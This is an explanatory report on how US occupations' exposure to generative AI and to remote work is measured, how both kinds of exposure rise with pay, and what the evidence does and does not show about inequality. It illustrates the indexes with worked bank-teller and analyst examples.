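# Occupations Exposed to Both AI and Remote Work: How Exposure Varies with Pay and What It Means for Inequality

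## What exposure means and why pay matters

Two changes have altered how people work since 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic sent a large share of office workers home, and many of them still work there for some or all of the week. Generative AI then brought software such as ChatGPT, which writes text and computer code or makes images on request. Economists use the word "shock" for a change from outside an occupation that alters the demand for its workers, their pay or how they do the job. These two shocks affect largely the same occupations, most of which pay well.

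That is in tension with the common claim that high-paid knowledge and professional service workers (analysts, engineers, lawyers, consultants) are insulated from economic shocks, meaning they lose less work or pay than other people, while low-paid workers lose the most. The claim drew support from the spring of 2020, when restaurants, hotels and shops closed and laid off staff while many professionals kept working from home.

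Suppose a financial analyst, a teller and a cleaner work in the same bank building. The analyst researches investments and writes reports, the teller cashes cheques and takes deposits, and the cleaner mops the floors in the evening. When the pandemic closed offices, only the analyst could work from home. When ChatGPT appeared, it could draft parts of the analyst's reports and answer some of the questions customers ask the teller, but it could not help the cleaner mop the floors. The analyst was the most exposed to both remote work and AI, and the cleaner was the least exposed.

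Exposure does not necessarily leave the analyst worse off. Being able to work from home mostly protected workers in 2020. Software that drafts reports might make the analyst more productive and better paid, or it might let the bank hire fewer analysts. The cleaner has almost no exposure of either kind but can still lose hours if the offices stay half empty.

The claim can be about exposure, meaning whose work a shock reaches, or about harm, meaning who loses jobs or pay. It could be true in one sense and false in the other, and the answer could differ between remote work and AI. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that exposure to AI rises with wages, which counts against the claim about exposure. The review also concluded that nobody yet knows whether exposure is good or bad for the workers concerned.

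### Two shocks, thirty-two months apart

The remote-work shock began in March 2020, when governments in the United States and much of the world closed workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, published in the first weeks of the pandemic, the economists Dingel and Neiman noted that in 2018 fewer than a quarter of full-time American workers did any work at home on an average day, and that those who did typically spent well under half their working hours there.

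The shift to remote work came within weeks and has only partly reversed. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a monthly online survey of working Americans that began in May 2020. In that first year, people with a four-year college degree worked 54.5% of their full paid days at home, compared with 31.4% for people with a high school education or less. By 2026 these figures had fallen to 30.8% and 19.1%, and most of the drop came before 2023. Across all workers, about 26% of paid days in July 2026 were worked at home. Over the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees were fully remote, 26% were hybrid (some days at home, some on site) and 62% worked entirely on site.

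An online survey probably over-represents people who are comfortable with computers, and Barrero and colleagues think this bias is greatest among the least educated. If so, the 19.1% is too high and the true gap by education is wider. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) shows that American surveys disagree widely on how common home working is, mostly because they define it differently and question different populations. When the surveys are made comparable, home working accounts for about a quarter of paid workdays in 2025.

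The AI shock dates from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has spread more slowly than remote work did, because no government order pushed people into it and workers or their employers had to choose it. Gallup began asking about AI at work in 2023, when 21% of American workers used it at least occasionally, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, as Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows, but only 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily.

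Generative AI use looks smaller when measured in hours than in number of users. In a separate national survey, summarised in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026), 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. But workers used it in only 6.3% of all working hours. Remote work takes up roughly four times as large a share of working time, though the comparison is inexact because AI use is counted in hours and remote work in whole days.

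### Occupations, tasks and exposure

An occupation is a group of jobs with similar duties, and a task is one piece of the work those jobs involve. Almost all research on exposure in the United States starts from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database sponsored by the Department of Labor that lists the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. On its website, O*NET OnLine, the analyst's tasks include building financial models, drawing charts from spreadsheets and looking after clients. The teller's tasks include verifying deposits that arrive by armoured car, calculating interest and writing to customers about discrepancies.

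Exposure to AI is a matter of degree, and few occupations have none. For example, *Janitors and Building Cleaners* (2025), an occupational profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists ordering supplies and reporting major repairs to managers alongside mopping and removing rubbish. A chatbot could help with the first two.

AI exposure means either the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or how much workers use AI for those tasks. Neither measure shows whether workers gain or lose, and the two can differ widely. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which of those they used generative AI for. They pooled four rounds of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, and compared each occupation's actual AI use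 with the use predicted from its exposure score. The predicted share of tellers using AI at work was 51.8%, but the actual share was 18.1%.

The rate of AI use among bank tellers is barely above the 13.8% among janitors and building cleaners. Among personal financial advisers, whose work resembles a financial analyst's, it is 79.7%. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, limits on confidential data and standardised routines hold back clerical workers such as tellers, but they did not test these explanations directly. A bank that relaxed its rules might close much of the gap quickly. For now, tellers rank well up an index based on what AI could do but near cleaners on one based on actual use.

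Remote-work exposure is how much of an occupation people can do away from the workplace, or how often employers offer it that way. A narrower term, teleworkable, describes an occupation that people could do entirely from home, judged by its tasks. Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs were teleworkable, after ruling out occupations whose O*NET entries involve such things as daily outdoor work or operating vehicles. They describe the figure as an upper bound because they ignored many lesser obstacles to working at home. They also found that people could do most finance jobs from home, but finance includes bank tellers, who work in branches and handle cash, as well as analysts, who can work from home. Because such different jobs may exist even within one company, it is better to compare occupations than industries.

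### Pay gaps between jobs and inside them

A wage gradient describes how exposure, or harm, rises or falls with pay across occupations. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37% of jobs can be done at home and that these jobs account for 46% of all wages, assuming everyone works the same hours. Average pay is therefore about 45% higher in teleworkable jobs than in the rest, so exposure to remote work rises with pay. Harm need not follow the same pattern, and the claim that professionals are insulated implies that it falls as pay rises.

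Official pay data show where the three workers in the bank building fall on this scale. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts* (2026), half of financial and investment analysts earned more than $102,740 in May 2025, about twice the $50,980 median for all American occupations. The Bureau's *Tellers* (2026) gives a median of $43,030 for tellers, and O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives $36,840 for cleaners.

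| Occupation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | $63,720 | $102,740 | $180,860 | 2.8 |
| Tellers | $34,360 | $43,030 | $49,680 | 1.4 |
| Janitors and cleaners | $28,640 | $36,840 | $50,270 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the 90/10 ratio, which is the pay of the worker at the 90th percentile, who earns more than nine in ten of the group, divided by the pay of the worker at the 10th percentile, who earns more than one in ten. Economists use this ratio for whole countries as well as single occupations. A larger ratio means a wider gap between high and low earners.

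Inequality between occupations is the pay gap between different jobs. For example, the median analyst earns 2.8 times as much as the median cleaner. Inequality within occupations is the pay gap among people in the same job. The 90th-percentile analyst also earns 2.8 times as much as the 10th-percentile analyst. A shock can push the two kinds of inequality in opposite directions. If AI helped weaker analysts catch up with stronger ones and raised analysts' pay overall, inequality among analysts would fall while the gap between analysts and cleaners grew.

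An exposure index normally gives every analyst the same score, whether the analyst earns $60,000 or $180,000. But Bick and colleagues found that a worker's detailed occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses generative AI at work. Most of the variation is among people in the same occupation, so an occupational score cannot capture it.

### Finding harm with difference-in-differences

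Checking which exposed occupations are shrinking is an obvious but imperfect way to look for harm. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), which links AI exposure to official employment forecasts, reports that exposed professional occupations such as accountants and engineers should grow, while exposed clerical ones such as payroll clerks should keep shrinking. Banking jobs fit this pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of financial analysts to rise by 7% between 2025 and 2035 and the number of tellers to fall by 13%. On these forecasts, AI appears to spare well-paid workers and hurt the rest.

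But the Bureau attributes the decline in teller jobs to online banking, more capable cash machines and video kiosks that let one teller serve several locations. Bank branches were also already closing. An occupation can be exposed to AI and lose jobs for reasons that have little to do with AI, so researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the shock, which no one can observe directly. Much of the research on AI and remote work estimates this using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes changed in a more exposed group with how they changed in a less exposed one.

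Take an imaginary city with 1,000 analysts and 1,000 cleaners in October 2022, just before ChatGPT, and count them again two years later.

| | October 2022 | October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts (more exposed to AI) | 1,000 | 1,020 | +20 |
| Cleaners (less exposed to AI) | 1,000 | 1,060 | +60 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −40 |

The cleaners' growth suggests that the city's economy was expanding and that without AI the analysts might have gained 60 jobs too. They gained only 20, so the method estimates the effect of AI as 40 lost jobs. An occupation can grow and still show a loss because the method measures loss relative to the other group. If some would-be analysts took cleaning work instead, the estimate would overstate the damage, because AI would have increased the number of cleaners, who are the comparison group.

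Measuring AI's effect by comparing analysts with cleaners requires assuming that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and they usually test it by checking whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the change. That test is unusually weak for AI because the years just before November 2022 include the pandemic, which affected analysts and cleaners very differently. Those years are therefore a poor guide to the groups' normal trends.

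Remote work can also distort the comparison after November 2022. Suppose the city's banks, now used to managing people remotely, moved 25 analyst jobs to cheaper places over the same two years. AI would then have eliminated only 15 analyst jobs, but the table would still attribute all 40 losses to it. Remote work would be an omitted variable, an unmeasured cause whose effect is wrongly attributed to a measured cause correlated with it. Barrero and colleagues found that AI use is lowest among people who work entirely on site, so real estimates could have this problem. Comparing tellers with cleaners would remove most of it, because both jobs are done on site, but would attribute to AI the jobs that tellers lost to online banking and cash machines.

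## How exposure is measured and how it varies with pay

To rank occupations by exposure for a difference-in-differences study, economists use an exposure index, which gives each occupation a score. Some indexes estimate what people could do at home or what AI could do for them. Others record what employers advertise or what people ask a chatbot to do. Exposure rises with pay in nearly all of them, but unevenly, and how steeply it rises depends on choices that careful researchers make differently.

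### Jobs that people could do from home

Dingel and Neiman classified an occupation as teleworkable unless it met any of fifteen disqualifying criteria. They based these criteria on two O*NET surveys, one on working conditions and one on job activities, with about 25 people answering each question for a typical occupation. They ruled out an occupation if, for instance, most respondents spent most of their time walking or running, if respondents used email less than once a month on average, or if respondents rated handling objects or working directly with the public as very important.

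Every computing job passed, as did 88% of jobs in business and financial operations, which includes financial analysts, and 65% of jobs in office and administrative support, which includes tellers. No jobs in food preparation or in cleaning and grounds maintenance passed.

Some occupations are classified as not teleworkable because of a single survey question. They account for 14% of employment, and the question is most often about working directly with the public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the method so that neither working with the public nor rarely using email rules an occupation out, but the work must involve using a computer and sitting in an indoor, climate-controlled place. The classification of teachers is also doubtful. Dingel and Neiman's rules classify 98% of the 8.8 million American teachers as teleworkable, which seemed sensible while schools were teaching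 online in 2020. Reclassifying them as not teleworkable would lower the 37% estimate by about six percentage points.

Teleworkable jobs account for 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, so their average pay is 46 ÷ 37 = 1.243 times the average for all jobs. The other 63% of jobs account for 54% of wages, so their average pay is 54 ÷ 63 = 0.857 times the overall average. Teleworkable jobs therefore pay 1.243 ÷ 0.857 = 1.45 times as much as other jobs, a gap of 45%. The gap in annual earnings is wider if people in teleworkable jobs work longer weeks.

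A 45% gap between averages can have many exceptions. Doctors and nurses earn more than most office clerks, yet only 5% of health practitioners' jobs are teleworkable.

### Jobs that employers advertise as remote

Employers do not offer remote work in every job that allows it. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do offer it. The team collected nearly 600 million online job advertisements, posted between January 2014 and June 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and split them into 3.4 billion short passages. Three readers labelled each of 10,000 sample passages by whether it offered the right to work remotely at least one day a week. The team used those labels to train a small language model, which classified the rest. An advertisement counts as remote if any of its passages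 is classified as offering remote work, and an occupation's exposure is the share of its advertisements that count as remote.

Training a model was worthwhile because keyword searches make mistakes. For example, an advertisement for staff to "work from home care facilities" contains the phrase "work from home" but does not offer remote work. On passages held back for testing, the model made mistakes about 2% of the time, a sixth of the rate for a keyword list.

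The American share of job advertisements offering remote work rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026, and the British share reached nearly 17%. The share is higher in occupations with higher earnings, more education and more computer use. Dingel and Neiman's classification also rises with pay, but the two measures agree only loosely about particular occupations. In 2025, occupations that Dingel and Neiman had classified as teleworkable offered remote work in 16% of American advertisements on average, compared with 4% for the rest. But the share was 38% in one occupation they had classified as not teleworkable, and close to zero in some they had classified as teleworkable. Hansen and colleagues conclude that remote work depends on how employers choose to design jobs as well as on what the technology permits.

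Job advertisements also understate remote work. In the survey by Barrero and colleagues, 38% of full-time employees were hybrid or fully remote, about four times the share of advertisements that mention remote work. Some employers leave it out because they take it for granted in certain jobs or prefer to negotiate it during hiring. If these omissions are more common in well-paid jobs, the advertisements understate how much remote work increases with pay.

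### AI exposure by ability

Felten, Raj and Seamans devised the AI Occupational Exposure index before ChatGPT existed, and *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) explains how they built it. The index scores a job's exposure to AI based on the abilities the job requires. O*NET describes more than 800 occupations in terms of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and keeping a steady hand. Felten, Raj and Seamans listed ten applications of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and asked a large group of online workers how closely each application related to each ability. They added up the answers to give each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is the average across its abilities, with more weight on the ones that matter most in that job.

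The 2023 paper recalculated the scores using only language modelling, the application behind ChatGPT. Telemarketers and several kinds of university teacher were among the most exposed, and exposure tended to be higher in better-paid occupations.

Abilities are a coarse guide to what people do at work. A telemarketer and a nurse both need to understand speech, but a chatbot can take over far more of the telemarketer's conversations.

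### AI exposure by task

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored tasks directly. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and their index has become the standard one. They defined a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and the model GPT-4 separately gave O*NET tasks one of these labels:

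- E0, if a language model would not save that much time.
- E1, if a chatbot on its own would.
- E2, if it would take extra software built around the model, such as a program that searches a company's records.

A fourth label, for tasks that also need image tools, counts as E2 in the results. The main score for an occupation, called beta, is

β = (share of tasks labelled E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks labelled E2).

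E2 tasks get half credit because the extra software they need would require investment. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, alpha, which counts only E1 tasks, and an upper bound, zeta, which gives E2 tasks full credit. O*NET divides an occupation's tasks into core and supplemental, and core tasks usually count double.

Here is the calculation for a simplified bank teller with five tasks. The labels follow the rules Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters, but the choice of tasks and of which ones are core is only for illustration.

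| Task | Weight | Label | Credit | Weight × credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash cheques and pay out money | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verify deposits that arrive by armoured car | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer customers' questions about their accounts | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calculate interest | 1 | E2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write to customers about discrepancies | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | | | 3.5 |

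Beta is 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44. Handling cash is physical work, so it scores 0. Drafting a letter counts in full because a chatbot can do it unaided, while answering questions about an account counts as half because it requires software that can read the bank's records. Calculating interest is harder to label because banks already have programs that do it. In a worked example, Eloundou and colleagues labeled booking a restaurant table E2 (exposed with additional software) because a language model could operate the existing booking system, and the same reasoning applies here. A rater who chose E0 (not exposed) instead would lower beta to 0.38. The lower bound, alpha, is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, and the upper bound, zeta, is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63.

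Eloundou and colleagues compared scores with pay by using O*NET's Job Zones, which group occupations by how much preparation they require. Their results from human raters, with each task counting equally, were:

| Job Zone | Preparation | Examples | Median income | Average beta | Workers in occupations with beta above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Dishwashers | $30,230 | 0.06 | 0% |
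| 2 | 3 to 12 months | Tellers, customer service representatives | $38,215 | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | $54,815 | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2 to 4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | $77,345 | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 4 years or more | Lawyers, pharmacists | $81,980 | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Exposure rises with income up to Job Zone 4, which covers occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree. It is slightly lower for the most highly trained workers.

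Pay itself seems to have little to do with exposure. When Eloundou and colleagues predicted the human exposure ratings from salary and eight earlier measures of how routine, manual or automatable an occupation is, salary was no longer a statistically significant predictor. They also found that occupations that rely on writing and programming score high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking score low. Well-paid people are more exposed largely because more of them write or program at work.

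### AI exposure by actual use

An occupation can have a high beta without anyone in it using AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, tried to measure how much of the potential people have taken up. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and could match its conversations to O*NET tasks. They counted only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as at least partly exposed and that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task that people hand over to Claude entirely gets full credit, and one where Claude helps the worker gets half. An occupation's score, called observed exposure, is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

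Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67% of their work covered, and financial analysts are also among the most exposed. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, have a score of zero. Even where AI use is common, it is far below its potential. In computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, beta is 94% and observed exposure is 33%.

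The claim that "exposed workers earn 47% more" comes from these scores. Anthropic's study compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure, leaving out the 45% in between. The pay data come from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot have caused the gap. The two groups also differ in education: 17.4% of the most exposed workers had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed.

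Claude's users are not typical of all workers, and many use it for coding, which helps explain why programmers rank first in exposure. People who work where Claude is banned or unknown look unexposed even if they use another chatbot every day.

Another calculation from Claude conversations shows a weaker link with pay. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, defined an occupation's exposure as its share of all Claude conversations, giving more weight to tasks that workers perform often. They compared exposure with hourly pay in 2024 among people of similar age, education, sex and race in similar industries and kinds of job. A 1% increase in exposure went with 0.5% higher pay. When they separated automation from complementary use, which they call augmentation, 1% more automation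 went with 2.3% lower pay and 1% more complementary use went with 2.5% higher pay.

Average pay follows a similar pattern. It is $55 an hour in the ten occupations where complementary use exceeds automation by the most, which include software developers and university teachers. In the ten where automation exceeds complementary use by the most, it is $33, below the overall average of $37.62.

The signs of these estimates are more believable than their sizes. If a 1% increase in exposure went with 0.5% higher pay, doubling exposure would go with about 41% higher pay, which does not fit Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns's description of the link as minor. Occupations with a lot of automation also tend to have a lot of complementary use, which makes it hard to estimate the two separately. Their measure also depends on how the census groups jobs. For example, university teachers account for 20% of all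 conversations partly because that census category combines 37 O*NET occupations.

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns sometimes write as if AI were changing pay, but their wage data are from 2024, and Anthropic first published its conversation data in early 2025. A better explanation may be that well-paid people do more of the kind of work in which a chatbot is a useful assistant, which would produce the same pattern even if AI had not changed anyone's pay.

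### Exposed jobs with modest pay

Clerical and customer service workers are the main exception to the rule that exposure rises with pay. Tellers earn less than the national median, and customer service representatives are in the same low Job Zone, yet customer service representatives are second on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's average beta for office and administrative occupations was 90%, almost as high as for computing and mathematical ones. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 rated correspondence clerks and proofreaders almost as exposed as mathematicians and blockchain engineers.

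Skilled manual workers are an exception in the other direction, with relatively high pay but low exposure. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations people enter through an apprenticeship had a median income of $55,995 and an average beta of 0.04. Occupations that typically require some college but no degree had a lower median income, $40,970, but a higher average beta, 0.39.

British data show the same pattern. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) ranked workers by AI exposure, with 100 as the most exposed, and averaged the positions within each skill group. Senior managers, professionals and technicians averaged 69, and junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers averaged 65. The average was only 29 for skilled trades, personal services and sales, and 14 for machine operatives and workers in elementary jobs.

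AI exposure differs more between desk work and manual or in-person work than between high-paid and low-paid jobs. Exposure rises with pay mainly because so many of the lowest-paid jobs are manual. Among desk workers, a clerk earning $43,000 and a manager earning $100,000 may have similar exposure scores.

### How far the indexes disagree

Researchers increasingly use AI models to rate exposure. To test whether the choice of model matters, Henseke and colleagues gave nine models from three companies the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. Each model estimated the likelihood that AI would save at least a quarter of the time on the task. The team then weighted these ratings by how important individual British workers had said each task was in their own job.

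The models ranked jobs in largely the same order. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. But their scores differed widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% in one model and 38% in another.

Human choices affect the measured level of exposure just as much. Raising the required time saving alone from a quarter to a half cut the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but barely changed their ranking. In the original American study, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when only the human raters' E1 labels counted, and up to 49% did when E2 tasks got full credit. Any claim that a certain percentage of jobs is "highly exposed to AI" depends heavily on such choices.

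The half-credit for E2 tasks is the most awkward setting because it is a guess about software that did not exist when the raters did their work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), in which seven AI models rated 18,796 task-occupation pairs, attributes most of the difference between its index and the dominant 2023 index to this choice and concludes that no data can settle it. Henseke and colleagues tried to estimate the right weight from how often workers reported using AI. Most of their estimates were below 0.5, but changing the weight barely changed how well the index predicted who used AI.

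The weight given to E2 tasks matters more for the wage gradient. On the human ratings, average exposure in Job Zone 4 exceeds that in Job Zone 1 by 0.20 if E2 tasks count for nothing, by 0.41 if they count for half and by 0.62 if they count in full. The absolute gap in exposure between well-paid and badly paid work should therefore widen as companies build more software around language models, though Job Zone 4 scores nearly eight times as high as Job Zone 1 whichever weight is used. *Who Counts as Exposed?* found that exposure also shifts towards higher-paid occupations when raters are given more context about each task, and when scores are adjusted to match how one platform's customers use AI.

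The broad pattern still held in all nine models in the British study. The gap between the two higher-skilled groups and the two lower-skilled ones averaged 37 percentile points across the models and was never below 31. The much smaller gap between professionals and the group containing clerical workers is less certain, because two of the nine models reversed it.

Indexes of exposure to older technologies rank jobs quite differently from Henseke and colleagues' ranking for generative AI. Their ranking has a correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's estimates of which occupations computers could automate, and of −0.47 with an index of exposure to robots. Earlier automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical work, which gives some basis to the belief that new technology affects low-paid workers most. Generative AI affects a different set of jobs, with clerical work the main overlap.

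Agreement among the newer indexes is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them draw on the same O*NET descriptions. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, lists this as a limitation of its own comparisons. An error in O*NET's description of a teller would affect every index that relies on it. The British index avoids that problem because its task data come from a separate survey of workers, and it still correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with other indexes built for generative AI. But AI models may share a different bias, since all of them were probably trained on the same public commentary about which jobs AI will change, and averaging nine models cannot remove a mistake they have in common.

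A better test is whether the scores predict who uses AI. In survey data used by Henseke and colleagues, the share of British workers who said they used AI software at work rose from 18% in late 2023 to 25% in the first half of 2024. Among the most exposed fifth of workers, use rose from 31% to 47% after adjusting for age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. Among the least exposed fifth, it went from 9% to 7%, a change too small to be meaningful. A randomly chosen worker who uses AI has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen worker who doesn't about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores had no predictive value.

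The exposure index is a useful but far from perfect predictor of who uses AI, and part of its predictive power reflects computer use in general. Within broad occupational classes, workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to use AI than those at the 25th. After Henseke and colleagues accounted for whether people used other workplace technology, such as decision-support software, the difference shrank to 15 points. People in jobs that the press describes as exposed may also be more likely to call their software AI, which would make the index look more accurate than it is.

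### What an index cannot show

An exposure score does not show whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns took a step towards separating the two by splitting AI use into automation and complementary use, but this split describes what happens in a chat window and not how employers respond.

Adding up tasks also assumes that a job is the sum of its parts. Some tasks matter far more than others, and some are pointless unless another person has done the one before. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers had fairly high exposure when they did not weight tasks by importance, presumably because booking appointments and keeping records counted for as much as cutting hair. Task lists are also incomplete. The 44 activities in the British survey cover only about a third of working time.

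The scores also go out of date quickly. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* had to assume that a model could take in no more than about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarising a longer document or finding a recent fact online was therefore an E2 task. Chatbots can now do both without extra software, so many of those tasks should get full credit. Massenkoff and McCrory's index has the same problem because it gives no credit for tasks that the 2023 raters considered impossible, even if people now use AI for them.

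A more basic weakness is that every index takes today's tasks as given. *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a brief from the UN's International Labour Organization, points out that past technologies mostly reorganised work rather than replacing existing tasks one by one. Online banking, for example, reduced the need for tellers without taking over note counting, so a task-by-task score would have missed this effect.

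## Occupations exposed to both shocks, to one or to neither

The two kinds of exposure divide occupations into four groups. In the bank building, the teller is exposed only to AI and the cleaner to neither. The analyst can work from home but is near the line between higher and lower AI exposure. The table gives other examples, with median annual pay in the United States.

| | People can largely do the job from home | People mostly have to be on site |
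|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | Software developers ($136,000), management consultants ($101,000), accountants ($82,000) | Bookkeeping clerks ($49,000), general office clerks ($44,000), tellers ($43,000), receptionists ($37,000) |
| Less exposed to AI | Financial managers ($162,000), lawyers ($151,000), sales managers ($138,000), family therapists ($64,000) | Electricians ($62,000), construction labourers ($47,000), janitors ($37,000) |

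The pay figures are Bureau of Labor Statistics medians, rounded to the nearest $1,000. The figures for software developers, tellers and janitors are for May 2025, and the rest are for May 2024. Mixing the years makes little difference, because the average American wage rose by 2.7% between them.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of hiring in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI index and by the share of job advertisements that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. Software developers, accountants and management consultants came near the top of both rankings. Electricians, janitors and construction labourers came near the bottom of both.

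The examples of jobs exposed to only one shock come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records. They used the same AI index but took their measure of remote work from Dingel and Neiman. They also list file clerks among the jobs exposed to AI alone, and social workers who treat mental illness and addiction among those exposed mainly to remote work.

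### How closely the two rankings agree

Lambert and Schindler's two rankings cover 683 occupations and have a rank correlation of 0.77 out of a possible 1. The formula for this statistic is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of occupations and d is the gap between an occupation's positions in the two rankings. With n = 683 and ρ = 0.77, the average d² is about 17,900, so the typical gap (the square root of that average) is about 134 places. If the two rankings were unrelated, it would be about 279 places. Knowing how easily people can do a job from home therefore roughly halves the error in guessing its place in the AI ranking.

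The correlation also gives a rough idea of how many occupations belong in each cell. If the table split each ranking at its midpoint and the scores followed a bell curve, about 39% of occupations would be in the upper half of both rankings and 39% in the lower half of both. About 11%, or roughly 70 occupations, would be exposed mainly to AI, and another 11% mainly to remote work. The shares of workers could differ, because workers are spread unevenly across occupations.

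Mismatches are even rarer at the extremes of AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and found only two teleworkable occupations in the lowest fifth and few non-teleworkable ones in the highest.

The 0.77 correlation excludes community and social service jobs, teaching, protective services, farming and the military, which Lambert and Schindler dropped partly because hiring in these fields is often centralised. Including family therapists, one of the clearest cases of a job exposed mainly to remote work, would lower the correlation, but farm labourers would probably rank low on both measures and raise it.

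### Why the same jobs rank high on both

Most of the overlap comes from work that people do on a computer. Language models need digital input and produce digital output, and people working at home need to receive and send their work digitally. Accounting meets both conditions because accountants can receive records and send back accounts electronically, while rewiring a house meets neither.

The overlap is unlikely to come from the two measures sharing O*NET data. Lambert and Schindler measured remote-work exposure from job advertisements and AI exposure from ratings of O*NET tasks, and the two measures still agreed closely.

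Some jobs are exposed to AI alone partly because a single on-site duty affects the two indexes differently. Dingel and Neiman class an occupation as not teleworkable if it meets any one of their criteria, whereas the AI index averages over tasks. A receptionist may spend most of the day on bookings, messages and records, and a chatbot could help with much of that. But someone has to be at the front desk when visitors arrive. That duty makes the occupation not teleworkable but only slightly lowers its AI score.

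Family therapists and managers, by contrast, are exposed to remote work but not to AI. They can hold therapy sessions and staff meetings by video call. But a task counts as exposed to AI only if a language model would at least halve the time it takes, and drafting software does not halve the length of a therapy session.

Some jobs exposed to AI alone are not clerical. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives software engineering as an example of a job that people can do remotely and mechanical engineering as one they cannot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place mechanical engineers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Mechanical engineers' median pay was about $102,000 in May 2024, more than twice that of tellers.

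### Jobs that change cells

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe lawyers and managers as having relatively low AI exposure for teleworkable work, so calling them "less exposed to AI" without that comparison is misleading. Among all occupations, their lists put lawyers, sales managers and financial managers in the second most exposed fifth, along with management consultants and financial analysts. Lawyers and consultants are in different cells of the table mainly because one study compared lawyers with other remote jobs and the other compared consultants with all occupations.

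If the cutoff were the median occupation, lawyers and managers would join software developers as exposed to both shocks. The group exposed only to remote work would lose its best-paid occupations and keep jobs such as social work, which has middling AI exposure. Most well-paid office work would then be exposed to both.

Measures based on actual AI use would move tellers down, close to the janitors, and sales managers up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped occupations by how often people had Claude do the related tasks rather than help with them. In data from September 2025 to April 2026, sales managers were among the examples in the highest group. Financial analysts are among the most exposed occupations in Massenkoff and McCrory's index of observed use, which would put the analyst in the bank building firmly among those exposed to both shocks.

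The table changes completely when it uses an index of older technology. In *Software automation and teleworkers as complements and substitutes* (2024), Baldwin and Okubo plotted American occupations by Dingel and Neiman's classification and by Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of which jobs computers could automate. They split the plot into quadrants at the average of each measure. Occupations fell in all four, with no clear correlation between the two measures. About 12 million workers, or 10% of those classified, were in occupations above average on both.

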